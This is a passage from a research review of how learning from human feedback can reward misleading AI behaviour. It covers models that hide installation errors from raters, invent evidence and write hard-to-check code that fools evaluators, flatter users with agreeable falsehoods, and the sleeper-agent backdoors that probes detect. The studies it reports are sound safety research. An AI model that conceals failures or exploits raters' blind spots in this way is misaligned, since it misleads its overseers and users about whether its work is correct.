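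In another example, the agent installs Python and can then add NumPy, a library for numerical computing. Installing NumPy successfully is worth 5 points, and a failed attempt loses 1. By default, a successful installation prints nothing. The agent can ask for a detailed log, but the rater dislikes reading it, so a success with the log is worth only 4 points. If half of all attempts succeed, trying without the log adds 2 points on average, trying with it adds 1.5, and skipping NumPy adds nothing.

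Let $t$ be the probability the rater assigns to NumPy having been installed when the log shows nothing about it. To the rater, skipping NumPy then looks worth $5t$ points, and a quiet installation looks worth only $2.5t - 0.5$, because half the attempts end in a visible failure. The quiet installation is actually the best option, but it always looks worse than skipping NumPy. Training favours skipping NumPy if $t$ is above 30% and the detailed log if it is below.

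Lang and colleagues checked these thresholds by training reward models on the choice probabilities of a simulated rater. The policies switched where the theory predicted in the CUDA example and in all but four of the tested settings in the NumPy example. These runs confirm the algebra but involve no human raters.

### What a correct model of the rater can recover

A developer who knew the rater's beliefs could account for them by training the reward model to find true rewards that, given those beliefs, explain the rater's choices. Lang and colleagues ask how much of the true reward this could recover with unlimited comparisons.

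Write the beliefs as a matrix $\mathbf{B}$, with a row for each sequence of observations and a column for each sequence of states. The choices reveal the believed returns $\mathbf{B}G$, up to a constant. Any change $G'$ with $\mathbf{B}G' = 0$ leaves every choice as it was, so the choices cannot rule it out. But returns must also be sums of rewards for individual states, which excludes many such changes. Let $\mathbf{\Gamma}$ be the matrix that turns state rewards into returns. The changes that remain possible are

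$$\ker\mathbf{B} \cap \operatorname{im}\mathbf{\Gamma}.$$

The kernel, $\ker\mathbf{B}$, contains the changes to the return function that average to zero under each of the rater's beliefs. The image, $\operatorname{im}\mathbf{\Gamma}$, contains the changes that some set of state rewards could produce. Lang and colleagues call the overlap the ambiguity, and prove that the rater's choices determine the return function up to a constant exactly when the ambiguity contains only zero.

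Some ambiguity remains in the CUDA example because a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent discarded error messages. If the rater thinks the two cases are equally likely, the rater's choices show only that the two rewards average 10. The true rewards are both 10, but −90 for logging errors and 110 for discarding them would fit the choices equally well. A reward model that learned those values would train the agent to hide errors, even with a perfect model of the rater.

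In the NumPy example, the ambiguity disappears. Logs that the rater can interpret with certainty show the penalty for a failed attempt and the return from installing Python and then failing to install NumPy. Adding the penalty back to that return gives the return from stopping after Python. Suppose the rater values a silent log at 4.5 points more than stopping after Python and is 90% confident that silence means success. A quiet success must then be worth $4.5/0.9 = 5$ points.

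Lang and colleagues compared the two kinds of reward learning in four settings, two for each example. Ordinary RLHF missed the best policy in all four, while learning with the correct beliefs found it in three. They attribute one of these successes to luck, in the CUDA example, where the ambiguity remained. They also give an example in which some reward functions that fit the feedback lead to worse policies than ignoring the rater's limited view.

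Nobody knows a rater's beliefs exactly. Lang and colleagues prove that if there is no ambiguity, a small enough error in the assumed beliefs causes at most a proportional error in the inferred returns, though the factor can be large. In the NumPy example, where a quiet success is worth 5 points, a developer who assumes 85% trust when the truth is 90% infers 5.3 points, while one who assumes 5% when the truth is 10% infers 10.

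### How much depends on the assumptions

The results depend heavily on the assumption that the rater interprets a silent log the same way throughout training, even if the policy starts hiding every error. Lang and colleagues prove that $J_{\text{obs}}$ equals $J$ for an ideal reasoner who knows the exact policy and how the environment works. If a policy always tried to install CUDA and hid its errors, such a rater would know that a silent log meant failure and would value the policy at its true 3 points, below the 3.5 for honest logging. But this rater could value the policy correctly without watching it at all, and Lang and colleagues call the case unrealistic.

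Raters who learn about the trick during training could still correct part of the problem. When the installation succeeds half the time, hiding failures stops being advantageous once the raters' suspicion passes 83%. But they could not learn how often silence hides a failure by reading more logs, so someone would have to inspect the machine. When the installation usually fails, greater suspicion only replaces hidden failures with pointless visible ones.

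A rater can also reward concealment while reasoning perfectly from a fixed expectation of how policies behave. Suppose some episodes begin with an unavoidable mishap that costs 10 points. The policy can then take a useful step that earns 1 point but reveals the mishap. If it skips the step, the episode looks like one that began well and earned 1 point. A rater who thinks both explanations equally likely values the ambiguous episode at −4.5 and the revealing one at −9. Training therefore teaches the policy to skip the useful step, which loses a point but hides the mishap.

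The theory treats individual choices as random but assumes enough comparisons to learn every choice probability exactly. Random mistakes in fewer than half of the labels would weaken the preference for silent failures without reversing it, so hiding errors would still raise the reward. Noise is a bigger problem for a developer trying to correct for the rater's beliefs. In the NumPy example with 10% trust, an error of 0.1 points in the measured gap becomes an error of 1 point in the inferred reward.

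Lang and colleagues consider their model optimistic, because real people do not calculate average returns over everything that might have happened, and they expect practical problems to be at least as bad. They also describe a case in which no way of rating leads the agent to aim for the best outcome. The agent can aim for outcome A, B or C. C is the best, but attempts at it sometimes end in A. The rater cannot tell B from C, so both get the same score. If that score is higher than A's, training favours aiming for B, which always succeeds. If it is lower, training favours aiming for A.

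### Beliefs about features

For complicated tasks, nobody could write down a rater's probability for every possible sequence of states. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, describe beliefs through features instead, such as whether a piece of code is valid or contains a security flaw. Each episode $\xi$ has true feature strengths $\lambda(\xi)$, while a rater who sees observation $o$ believes in strengths $\epsilon(o)$. With a reward $R_\omega$ for each feature $\omega$, the true and believed returns are

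$$G(\xi) = \sum_{\omega} \lambda_\omega(\xi)\,R_\omega, \qquad G_{\text{obs}}(o) = \sum_{\omega} \epsilon_\omega(o)\,R_\omega.$$

The learner finds feature rewards that explain the ratings, then applies them to the true features. This can take very little data. In one example, a child rates four stories that differ in rule-breaking, non-linear storytelling, scariness and moral lessons. The ratings give four equations, and solving them shows that the child likes non-linear stories and scariness but dislikes moral lessons and rule-breaking. More generally, the ambiguity disappears if weighted sums of the believed feature strengths can reproduce the true feature strengths of every possible episode.

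In another example, a rater judges four pieces of code and does not notice that one contains a security flaw. Since the rater never believes that a flaw is present, the ratings contain no information about how bad flaws are, and a reward function that favours flaws fits the ratings perfectly.

Adding one piece of code with a flaw that the rater notices solves the problem, even if the rater still misses the other flaw. If the rater gives valid code 3 points and the same kind of code with a visible flaw −7, the flaw must be worth −10. The learner can then assign −7 to the code with the missed flaw, although the rater gave it 3. Raters therefore need to recognise a flaw only in some cases, but the learner needs information that the missed flaw is present and that the rater overlooked it. The method replaces the problem of judging outputs with that of detecting their features and predicting which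 ones raters will notice.

Lang and Forré also relax the requirement that developers know the rater's features exactly. A developer's model covers the true one if it can represent every combination of true returns and ratings that the true model allows. If the covering model leaves no ambiguity, developers can use it to recover the correct returns. But a covering model always has at least as much ambiguity as the true one, and a more flexible model may fit too many reward functions.

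One example of this trade-off is a simulated hand that must press a button on a two-by-two grid, while the rater sees the grid from one side and cannot judge depth. If the learner allows each position to have any reward, it can add a point in one position and subtract a point in its mirror image without changing the ratings. If it assumes that mirror-image positions have equal rewards, this ambiguity disappears. The assumption is reasonable for a button, but the learner could not have inferred it from the ratings.

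For realistic tasks, Lang and Forré suggest using a foundation model, a large model trained on broad data, to supply both the true and the believed features. They hope its internal representations are rich enough for a linear map to translate them into the rater's concepts. Research on sparse autoencoders, which map a language model's internal activations to features that people can interpret, gives this hope some support. Lang and Forré call the proposal preliminary and leave experiments to future work. Even with accurate features, developers could not learn how bad a flaw is from raters who never noticed it in the outputs they rated, unless the developers already knew something about its value.

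## The experiment in which training made wrong answers more convincing, and the dispute over it

Lang and colleagues checked their theory only with simulated raters. They name a study by Wen and colleagues (ICLR 2025) as the work closest to theirs. That study measured how well real people judged a language model's outputs before and after RLHF. Training raised the evaluators' approval but hardly changed the share of correct outputs, and the evaluators accepted many more of the wrong ones. The cause of this result is in dispute because critics later found that the policy and the reward model lacked information they needed on one of the two tasks.

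### Two tasks with known answers

To measure rater error, Wen and colleagues chose two tasks for which other people had already established the true reward.

The question-answering task used passages and multiple-choice questions from the QuALITY dataset. A passage averages about 5,000 tokens, which takes most people around 15 minutes to read. Three to five people without a time limit had determined the correct answer to each question. Wen and colleagues kept only that answer and the most popular wrong one, so random guessing would be right half the time. The policy had to pick one of the two and write an argument for it. The true reward was 1 for the correct choice and 0 for the other, regardless of the argument's quality.

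The programming task used APPS, a collection of difficult algorithmic problems. The policy wrote a Python program, which earned a true reward of 1 only if it passed every test in the dataset for that problem. Each problem had 34 tests on average.

Wen and colleagues used a small policy for each task. For question answering, they fine-tuned Meta's Llama-2-7B on 531 sample answers with arguments. For programming, they fine-tuned DeepSeek-Coder-7B on 2,148 reference solutions. They then trained both policies with PPO.

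### Three training rewards

The experiment used two alternative reward models for question answering. The task-specific one learned from people's verdicts on 8,525 answers to similar questions, with arguments written by people or by GPT-4. The verdicts came from an earlier study of debate on the same reading task, in which judges had no time limit. The general reward model learned from 38,716 comparisons on Chatbot Arena, a website where users enter a prompt and choose the better of two language models' replies.

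For programming, Wen and colleagues had too few human verdicts to train a reward model, so they wrote a rule that imitated human evaluators. In a pilot study, evaluators usually judged a program by running a few simple tests, 2.4 on average, and avoided complicated inputs such as very large numbers. The training reward was therefore 1 if a program passed the two simplest tests for its problem and 0 otherwise. A test counted as simple if many of the starting policy's programs passed it.

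This rule, based on the two simplest tests, predicted people's verdicts fairly well. Its correlation with them was 0.59, compared with 0.63 between one person's verdict and another's. Actual correctness, measured by the full set of tests, had a correlation of only 0.49 with people's verdicts.

No human judged the policy's answers during training, so the policy could mislead people only if whatever raised its automatic score also convinced them. Wen and colleagues therefore consider human raters harder to exploit than a reward model, whose scores the policy receives directly.

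### The evaluators

Wen and colleagues hired 45 native English speakers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, through the freelance platform Upwork to judge the answers. After a trial round of ten arguments each, they kept 35 and dismissed those with very low accuracy, especially people who agreed with whatever the model wrote. To judge the programs, they hired 20 people, mainly students of computer science or electronic engineering, and kept 10. Some of the others had submitted verdicts that seemed to come from ChatGPT, or had written tests in the wrong format.

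The evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer and could consult the full passage. They had ten minutes to judge a program and could write and run their own tests. Nobody judged the same question twice or knew which policy had produced an output.

Each evaluator chose a confidence of 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% that the output was correct, and anything above 50% counted as approval. Correct verdicts earned more money. On programs, a correct verdict paid \$9 at full confidence and \$4 at the next level down, while a wrong one paid \$1 and \$2 respectively. "Unsure" always paid \$2. If an evaluator's verdict is right with probability $p$, full confidence earns on average

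$$9p + (1-p) = 1 + 8p$$

dollars, and the lower level earns $4p + 2(1-p) = 2 + 2p$. Full confidence pays better whenever $p$ is above one sixth, so an evaluator who cared only about money should always have claimed to be certain. Wen and colleagues wanted to discourage "unsure" verdicts, and they warn against reading the stated confidence as a real probability.

### What changed after training

The table shows approval and correctness as changes in percentage points, and the other two measures as values before and after training. The false positive rate is the share of wrong outputs that evaluators accepted.

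| Training reward | Approval | Correctness | Share of verdicts that were wrong | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task-specific reward model, questions | +6.0 | little change | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| General reward model, questions | +9.4 | −1.8 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Two simplest tests, programs | +14.3 | little change | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The false positive rates rose by 24.1, 23.5 and 18.3 percentage points. The paper's abstract gives two of these rises as "24.1%" and "18.3%", which understates them if read as relative increases. When the rate rose from 41.0% to 65.1%, evaluators accepted wrong answers 59% more often.

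The answers were hard to judge even before training, when over 40% of the evaluators' verdicts were wrong. After the model was trained with the task-specific reward, the evaluators did worse than chance.

The table also shows how $\bar{E}^{+}$ (wrong but accepted) and $\bar{E}^{-}$ (correct but rejected) changed. Their sum is the share of wrong verdicts, and their difference is approval minus correctness. With the general reward model, the sum rose by 7.4 points and the difference by $9.4+1.8=11.2$, so $\bar{E}^{+}$ rose by 9.3 points and $\bar{E}^{-}$ fell by 1.9. Relative to the starting policy, this is deceptive inflation. With the task-specific reward model, assuming correctness stayed exactly the same, $\bar{E}^{+}$ rose by 10.8 points and $\bar{E}^{-}$ by 4.8, so the evaluators also became worse at recognising correct answers.

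Wen and colleagues sampled 250 questions for each comparison, but calculated the false positive rate only on the 100 or so that both policies got wrong. If each output received one verdict, the standard error of each rise is about 7 points, so chance is unlikely to explain any of them. But the 1.8-point fall in correctness is too small to distinguish from no change.

### How wrong outputs misled people

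Both question-answering policies invented evidence. The starting policy's inventions were sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant to its answer, while the trained policy's looked relevant and authoritative. The trained policy also selected real fragments of the passage that seemed to support a wrong answer, so even an evaluator who looked them up could be misled. The starting policy's arguments sometimes began in favour of one answer and ended in favour of the other. After training, the arguments were more consistent and their reasoning errors were harder to spot.

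Much of this would count as better writing, and almost any training on human judgements would favour a consistent argument with relevant evidence over an incoherent one. But incoherence had been a useful sign that an answer was wrong, and training removed it without making the answers more accurate.

The programs followed a similar pattern. For one problem, a program had to find the length of the longest word outside brackets in a text and count the words inside them. The starting policy's program failed an evaluator's first test and all the tests in the dataset. The trained policy's program passed four of the evaluator's tests, which made the evaluator certain that it was correct, but it passed only 26.8% of the tests in the dataset.

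On another problem, the starting policy's program passed 58.3% of the dataset's tests and the trained policy's only 26.8%, yet people found the mistake more easily in the starting policy's program. It had a separate, clearly named function for the faulty step. The trained policy's program used nested loops and conditions that were hard to follow, so the evaluator relied on running tests, and the program passed every test the evaluator ran. Across the wrong programs, those from the trained policy had fewer helper functions and more possible paths through the code. They also contained fewer of the mistakes that evaluators looked for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

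Wen and colleagues suggest that the policy may have learned to predict and exploit the tests that people write. It had never received the evaluators' tests, but those tests were easy, and training had rewarded it for passing easy tests. The drop in readability is harder to explain this way, since the two-test reward depends only on what a program outputs.

### Checks on the result

A few easily misled evaluators could have produced the averages, so Wen and colleagues compared each evaluator's error rate on the two policies. The error rate was higher on the trained policy for 71% of evaluators with the task-specific reward, 76% with the general reward and 90% with the programming reward. The average rise was statistically significant in all three cases, though only barely for programming ($p = 0.049$), which had ten evaluators.

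The evaluators also worked at least as hard when judging the trained policy. On question answering, they used the full three minutes for both policies. On programming, they wrote slightly more tests, with more variety, for the trained policy's programs and spent an average of 558 seconds on them, compared with 540 on the starting policy's.

Wen and colleagues also trained policies directly on the true reward and had people judge a random 160 of the 250 questions. This time correctness improved, and false positives rose much less than with the other rewards. On programming, the evaluators' confidence also better predicted whether a program was right. This is some evidence that the flaws in the training rewards, rather than reinforcement learning in general, had made the wrong outputs convincing.

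For question answering, however, this control not only made the reward more accurate but also removed any incentive to argue well, because the true reward depended only on the chosen answer. Wen and colleagues report that the arguments were generally unconvincing and that evaluators often chose "unsure", which counts as withholding approval. A stricter control would have rewarded both correct answers and good arguments.

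### Unintended and intended sophistry

Wen and colleagues call the behaviour they found unintended sophistry, or "U-Sophistry". It occurs when ordinary training makes a model's wrong outputs more convincing to people, without any instruction or reward for deceiving them. In intended sophistry, researchers cause the misleading behaviour on purpose to study it, for example by prompting a model to deceive people, fine-tuning it on malicious examples, or using a reward designed to be exploited.

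The difference matters for methods of detecting misleading outputs, because researchers had tested these mostly on intended cases. Hubinger and colleagues had built "sleeper agents", language models trained to write flawed code whenever a certain trigger appears in the prompt. MacDiarmid and colleagues then detected the flawed code with a probe, a simple classifier that takes a model's internal activations as its input. They built the probe from two short dialogues in which an assistant is asked if it is a helpful AI, answering yes in one and no in the other. Subtracting one dialogue's activations from the other's gave a direction, and they scored each program by how far its activations lay along it. A randomly chosen flawed program scored as more suspicious than a randomly chosen sound one 99.3% of the time.

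Wen and colleagues tried a similar probe on their own programming policy. They replaced the single direction with a small neural network and searched over its settings and the policy layer it used. Even the best version did little better than chance.

One possible reason is that a sleeper agent has two modes, one for normal code and one for sabotage, which probably produce different activations. A policy that has learned a style that passes easy tests may write correct and incorrect programs in the same mode, with no internal representation of which are which. If so, no probe of this kind could tell them apart. But Wen and colleagues tested only one family of probes on one small model, so better probes or more capable policies might give a different result.

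### Missing stories

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR 2026), Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute that the training was ordinary. They had originally planned to extend the experiment to AI judges. When they ran the published code with the general reward model, they reproduced Wen and colleagues' curves, in which training reward rose and accuracy fell slightly. But the trained policy chose the same letter about 98% of the time, A in some runs and B in others. The starting policy that Wen and colleagues had released already chose B 88.5% of the time.

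The reason was in the code, which cut each story to its first 482 tokens, around a tenth of the average length, before giving it to the policy. Llama 2 can take 4,096 tokens, so some shortening was unavoidable, but not this much. Chandna and colleagues gave GPT-4o the full and shortened versions of each story and asked whether the shortened one was enough to determine the answer. GPT-4o judged it insufficient for 88.6% of the training questions and 86.4% of the validation questions. These figures depend on GPT-4o's judgement, though it picked the right answer more than 90% of the time when given the full story.

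The reward models received the question, the two possible answers and the policy's response, without the story. They could therefore give a higher score to an argument that sounded right, but they couldn't check it against the text. An invented quotation would score about the same as a genuine one in the same style.

Under these conditions, the policy had little chance of learning to answer correctly. Its accuracy was about 52% before training and 50% afterwards, and guessing would give 50%. It could reliably improve only its arguments. Since the policy could not answer most of the questions, the finding that RLHF raised approval without raising correctness is much less surprising.

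The control run trained on true correctness partly answers this criticism, because its accuracy on question answering did rise. If that run used the same shortened stories, the policy must have found some clues in the openings or in the wording of the answers. But the reward models could not have recognised most of those clues as signs of a correct answer.

In the programming task, the experiment's code cut problem descriptions to 384 tokens, which the critics estimate removed part of the description in 30 to 35% of cases. It also limited programs to 384 tokens. Chandna and colleagues suggest that the limit on program length may have encouraged dense code, and so may partly explain why the programs became harder to read. However, they would be somewhat surprised if these problems accounted for most of the effect on this task.

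### A rerun with the full stories

Chandna and colleagues then repeated the question-answering experiment with the general reward model, making three changes. They replaced Llama 2 with Llama-3.1-8B, which can take far longer inputs. They gave the full story to both the policy and the reward model. They rewrote the prompts, which now required the policy to set out its reasoning before choosing an answer and asked the reward model to judge correctness based on evidence.

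In the training run, accuracy rose from 36% to 70% over 30,000 episodes. The starting figure is below chance, presumably because responses that ended before reaching an answer counted as wrong. In a separate comparison, the policy's accuracy was 49% before reinforcement learning and 72% after. On either measure, training with a reward learned from human preferences now made the policy much better at the task.

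To test how much the stories mattered, Chandna and colleagues removed them from the reward model's input again and shortened them for the policy, but kept the new model and prompts. Accuracy stayed close to chance. They conclude that access to the full story accounts for much of the improvement.

They also report that reward hacking had already disappeared in this version, even without the full stories, but they use the term in its stricter sense, which requires the true reward to fall. If the training reward rose while accuracy stayed near chance, the policy was still getting reward for something other than correct answers, and its arguments may have become more persuasive. The original fall was only 1.8 points, so the practical difference between the two results is small.

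The new prompts describe a checker that compares each quotation with the story and marks exact matches, and they instruct the reward model not to trust the rest. This check alone might have discouraged invented quotations, which were among the main tactics in the original experiment. Chandna and colleagues didn't test the new model and the new prompts separately. Each run took about three days on eight high-end graphics processors, and they had a limited academic budget.

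### The reply

Chandna and colleagues' article includes a reply from the original researchers, who defend withholding the story from the reward model as a deliberate design choice. They argue that people with little time cannot check a long text for every answer, so a reward model without the text imitates the weak supervision such people would give. Earlier research on supervising capable models had also given judges less information than the models had. The researchers also argue that shortened inputs are common in popular software for reinforcement learning, and that many companies cannot afford the longer inputs that leading laboratories can.

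In their reply, Wen and colleagues also reject the charge that the sophistry was intended. They say they did not tell the policy to deceive, train it on examples of deception or explicitly reward deception. They accept that their rewards were flawed, but argue that the same is true for anyone who trains on human preferences. They call the study a "model organism", a system in which researchers deliberately create a problem to examine it, and accept that people may disagree about where intention begins.

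The original paper had presented the experiment differently, contrasting its own "standard, innocuous practices" with studies that use rewards designed to be exploited. It never mentioned that the reward models lacked the stories. A commenter on *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, the version of the critique on the forum LessWrong, objected that they had not understood the work as a model organism and that later papers citing it had not treated it as one either. For example, *The Policy Cliff* (2025), a theoretical paper on how small changes in a reward can cause large changes in a policy, cites the 9.4-point rise in approval and the 1.8-point fall in correctness as compelling evidence of what standard RLHF does.

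### What each side establishes

The comparison with hurried raters is only partly convincing. Even in three minutes, the human evaluators in the experiment could search the passage for a quotation, read the paragraph around it, or look up a name, which a reward model without the passage can't do. When the reward model gives a high score to an invented quotation that an evaluator would have caught, the mistake is model error, and a reward model with the passage could have avoided it. The experiment therefore does not isolate rater ignorance as the cause of the policy's behaviour.

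But the evaluators' access to the passage also strengthens part of the result, because it means that optimising for plausibility against an automatic score was enough to mislead people who could have checked the answers. The evaluators had information that the reward model lacked and were paid for accuracy, yet they accepted many more wrong answers after training. Missing stories may explain why the policy learned to argue persuasively for answers it could not know, but they do not account for the evaluators' mistakes.

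The rerun also did not measure whether wrong answers became more convincing. Accuracy alone can't settle that question, as a made-up case shows. Suppose half of the starting policy's answers are right, and 20% of its answers, right and wrong alike, come with a persuasive argument. The reward model gives one point for a persuasive argument and nothing for a correct answer. With a penalty coefficient of $\beta = 1$, the optimal policy gives persuasive arguments 40% of the time, and its accuracy stays at 50%. If the reward model can also recognise correct answers and gives two points for them, and the policy can find them, accuracy rises to 88%. But 40% of the remaining wrong answers still come with a persuasive argument, twice the original share.

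Better information can therefore make wrong answers much rarer without making them easier to detect. In the critics' rerun, 28% of the answers were still wrong after training. If people accepted 70% of those, as they did in the original experiment, about 20% of all answers would be both wrong and accepted. At an accuracy of 50%, the figure would be 35%, so the change would be a large improvement for users. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study, so nobody knows what share of the wrong answers people would have accepted.

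They also did not test the task-specific reward model. They expect it to have the same problems, because it also lacked the stories, both when it learned from human verdicts and when it scored the policy. That seems likely, but the gain in accuracy might be larger or smaller with a task-specific model.

The dispute affects the programming result less. The policy received most problem descriptions in full and solved about 35% of the problems before training, so it was not merely guessing. Wen and colleagues designed the reward to be incomplete in a way they had already observed in real evaluators. This makes the programming result the better evidence that a policy can exploit a shortcut people actually take. It is weaker evidence about reward models learned from preferences, because the training reward was a rule that Wen and colleagues wrote, and only ten people judged the programs.

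The two sides disagree less about the risk than about how often it occurs. Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, and say that this has already happened in commercial systems trained on users' feedback. They object that the experiment is poor evidence of how strongly training on paid raters' judgements has the same effect. The objection succeeds for question answering, where a developer who gives the policy and the reward model the relevant documents should not expect approval to rise by nine points with no gain in accuracy.

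### Related evidence

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) similarly found, in a different setting, that ratings rose while language became more misleading. After RLHF, more than 80% of a model's responses received the top rating of five, which the paper describes as a 48% increase. On a test in which an assistant advises people in a marketplace, the model used more empty rhetoric, vague "weasel words", claims without evidence, and paltering, which means using true statements to create a false impression.

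The increases were smaller on a test of political neutrality. Weasel words rose by about 9.8% and empty rhetoric by 6.1%, while paltering and unverified claims each rose by around 4%. These results support the idea that training for approval can encourage misleading language. But they do not replicate the experiment by Wen and colleagues, because counting misleading phrases does not measure whether people become worse at telling right answers from wrong ones.

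Testing that would require new human evaluators and a policy that has the information to answer correctly. For programming, Wen and colleagues have already released their trained policy on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, under the title *Language Model Learns to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. Other researchers could give its programs to a larger group of evaluators, or train a new policy with complete problem descriptions and a higher length limit to see whether the code still becomes harder to read.

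## Limits of rewards learned from preferences

A recorded choice between two answers does not show whether the chosen answer was correct, easier to read, or closer to what the rater already believed. Studies of ordinary preference data have identified several features that can act as proxies for correctness, and developers can adjust for some of them.

### What a single choice leaves out

*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) argues that raters asked "which response is better?" must combine many judgements into one. Agreement with the user survives in the combined judgement, so on this view no amount of preference data can remove flattery. Wang and colleagues make much the same argument about wordiness and polite formatting, which they call "survivor features".

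A single comparison mixes the effects of accuracy, length and agreement. But answers combine these qualities in different ways, so a regression on many comparisons can estimate how much each one affects raters' choices. The regression can't identify the correct answers that raters failed to recognise.

A forced choice also hides whether the rater knew. Suppose that a fraction $k$ of raters can tell which of two answers is right, and choose it. The others can't tell but still have to choose, and they pick the better-looking answer with probability $s$. If the wrong answer looks better, the right one receives a share of

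$$k + (1-k)(1-s).$$

If a fraction $k$ of raters can judge which answer is right, and a fraction $s$ of the others vote for the wrong one, then with $k = 0.2$ and $s = 0.8$ the right answer gets 36% of the votes. It loses even though everyone who could judge voted for it. It gets a majority only if $k$ is above $1 - 1/(2s)$, which here is 37.5%. If the other raters replied "I cannot tell" and developers left those replies out, the right answer would get every remaining vote. But this helps only with raters who realise that they can't tell, and a confident answer may convince them that they can.

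### Confident wording

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested how much an answer's confident tone affects raters. They instructed several language models to answer either authoritatively or cautiously, and hid the instruction from the crowd-workers who marked factual errors. The researchers then checked a sample of the answers themselves. The table gives the share of answers in which each group found a factual error, excluding refusals.

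| Instruction to the model | Crowd-workers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The researchers found the most errors in the authoritative answers, while the crowd-workers found the fewest there. The researchers checked only about 60 answers in each style, so the difference between 20.3% and 24.6% could easily be chance, but the gap between the researchers' and crowd-workers' counts is much larger. Cautious answers may really have contained fewer errors, since they tended to be shorter and make fewer claims.

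Crowd-workers were instructed to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, but their pay works out to less than three minutes of work per pair of answers, so many of them probably lacked the time.

A separate group rated the same kind of output for overall quality, from 1 to 5. Refusing a reasonable request lowered this score the most, while factual errors lowered it much less. In the experiment on tone, quality scores correlated at 0.68 with how assertive an answer seemed. This doesn't establish that confidence raised the scores, because better answers may also sound more confident. But raters' judgement of one aspect of an answer does seem to affect their judgement of others. When Hosking and colleagues paired a prompt with an answer to a different prompt, crowd-workers correctly marked the answer as irrelevant, but also as less factual.

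Current reward models still penalise answers that express doubt. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five of them, including the top scorer on a standard benchmark, by adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to some answers. When the right answer contained this phrase, the models' accuracy at scoring it above wrong answers fell by 22.6% on average. All five also tended to score a wrong answer higher when it was direct than when it was hedged, so a policy trained on these scores would learn to sound certain whether or not it was right.

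### Length and layout

Length was the first of these substitutes that researchers measured in detail. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) grouped a policy's answers from before and after RLHF by length, then compared the rewards within each group. On WebGPT, a set of open questions with long answers, training raised the average length from 100 to 230 tokens and the average reward by 0.82 points. Within the groups, the reward rose by only 0.02 points, so about 98% of the gain came from longer answers. On technical questions from Stack Exchange, length accounted for less than half of the gain, perhaps because the answers were already close to the length limit.

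Singhal and colleagues then replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded answers only for reaching a target length. On WebGPT, the resulting policy beat the starting policy in 56% of comparisons, compared with 58% for ordinary RLHF. Language models judged these comparisons, and they may be biased towards longer answers. But length alone doesn't explain the result, because picking the longest of eight answers from the starting policy won only 48% of comparisons, even though those answers averaged 141 tokens and the trained policy's averaged 118. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty discouraged repetition, so the policy had to add description to reach the target length.

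Removing the preference for length proved difficult. When the researchers balanced the WebGPT comparisons by length, the correlation between length and reward disappeared, but the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, hardly better than guessing. Another intervention halved the correlation without reducing accuracy.

A preference for long or neatly formatted answers can come from the raters or from the reward model. To separate the two, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues used a language model to write pairs of answers that differed mainly in one feature, such as jargon or bullet points (*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, 2025). For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs. On average, the reward models disagreed with the majority of the human judges on 39.4% of pairs. They disagreed on more than half of the pairs that tested jargon or vagueness, but on only about 15% of those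 that tested lists and similar structure.

The reward models' training data help explain the difference. When only one of two answers had a list-like structure, raters chose it 65.5% of the time, so the reward models mostly reproduced a real human preference. That preference may be reasonable, since lists are often easier to read. When only one answer had jargon, raters chose it 54.4% of the time, and the reward models turned this slight preference into a strong one. The bias towards jargon is therefore mostly model error, and better fitting could reduce it. Further training on pairs in which the exaggerated version loses lowered the average disagreement, but only to 32.5%.

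Some newer reward models have learned to penalise length even at the expense of correctness. Fein and colleagues tested reward models on school mathematics problems, pairing a wrong answer with a right one that was either concise (171 words on average) or long-winded (477 words). An older model favoured the long-winded answers. Several newer models, whose developers had selected the training data to remove this bias, were more likely to score the wrong answer higher when the right one was long-winded than when it was concise.

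### Agreeable falsehoods

Researchers use "sycophancy" for several kinds of flattery. Praise for a dull question may please even a rater who knows the question is dull, which is a matter of taste. But agreement with a false claim usually wins approval because the rater doesn't know the claim is false. In that case, flattery exploits the rater's ignorance, as an invented quotation does.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested this with 266 common misconceptions, such as the belief that the sun looks yellow from space. In each prompt, a user stated the misconception and asked for a comment. They prepared a correction without an explanation, a correction with one, and a persuasive answer that agreed with the user. To make the agreeable answer as convincing as possible, they sampled 4,096 versions and kept the one a reward model scored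 highest.

The researchers then scored the answers with the reward model used to train Claude 2, an assistant that Anthropic released in 2023. The reward model scored the agreeable answer above the bare correction 95% of the time. The explained correction usually beat the agreeable answer, but it lost 45% of the time on the hardest misconceptions. The researchers defined difficulty by how likely Claude 2 rated each misconception to be true. The reward model may have had gaps in its knowledge similar to Claude 2's, so the 45% figure can't be attributed to human raters' ignorance alone.

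The human part of the experiment is better evidence for that. Five crowd-workers without internet access compared each agreeable answer with the explained correction. They usually chose the correction, but less reliably for harder misconceptions. The workers had not stated the misconceptions themselves, so they had no personal reason to want agreement.

The errors affected which answers optimisation selected. Sharma and colleagues instructed a model to flatter, drew 4,096 answers to each of the hardest misconceptions, and used the Claude 2 reward model to select one from each set. The selected answer was an agreeable falsehood about 75% of the time. A perfect judge would have had to accept one only about 25% of the time, so for roughly half of these misconceptions the reward model passed over an available truthful answer.

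Reward models can also err for reasons other than ignorance. Fein and colleagues took questions on which a reward model scored the right answer highest and added a wrong suggestion from the user. The five models then favoured the user's wrong answer between 24% and 63% of the time, so the suggestion must have changed the ranking.

### When training makes flattery more common

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when this preference changes a policy. They divided the starting policy's answers to a prompt containing a false belief into those that agree with the belief and those that correct it. Under weak optimisation, agreement becomes more common if the agreeing answers score higher on average than the correcting ones. The same rule predicted how often a simulated arm would open the wrong drawer.

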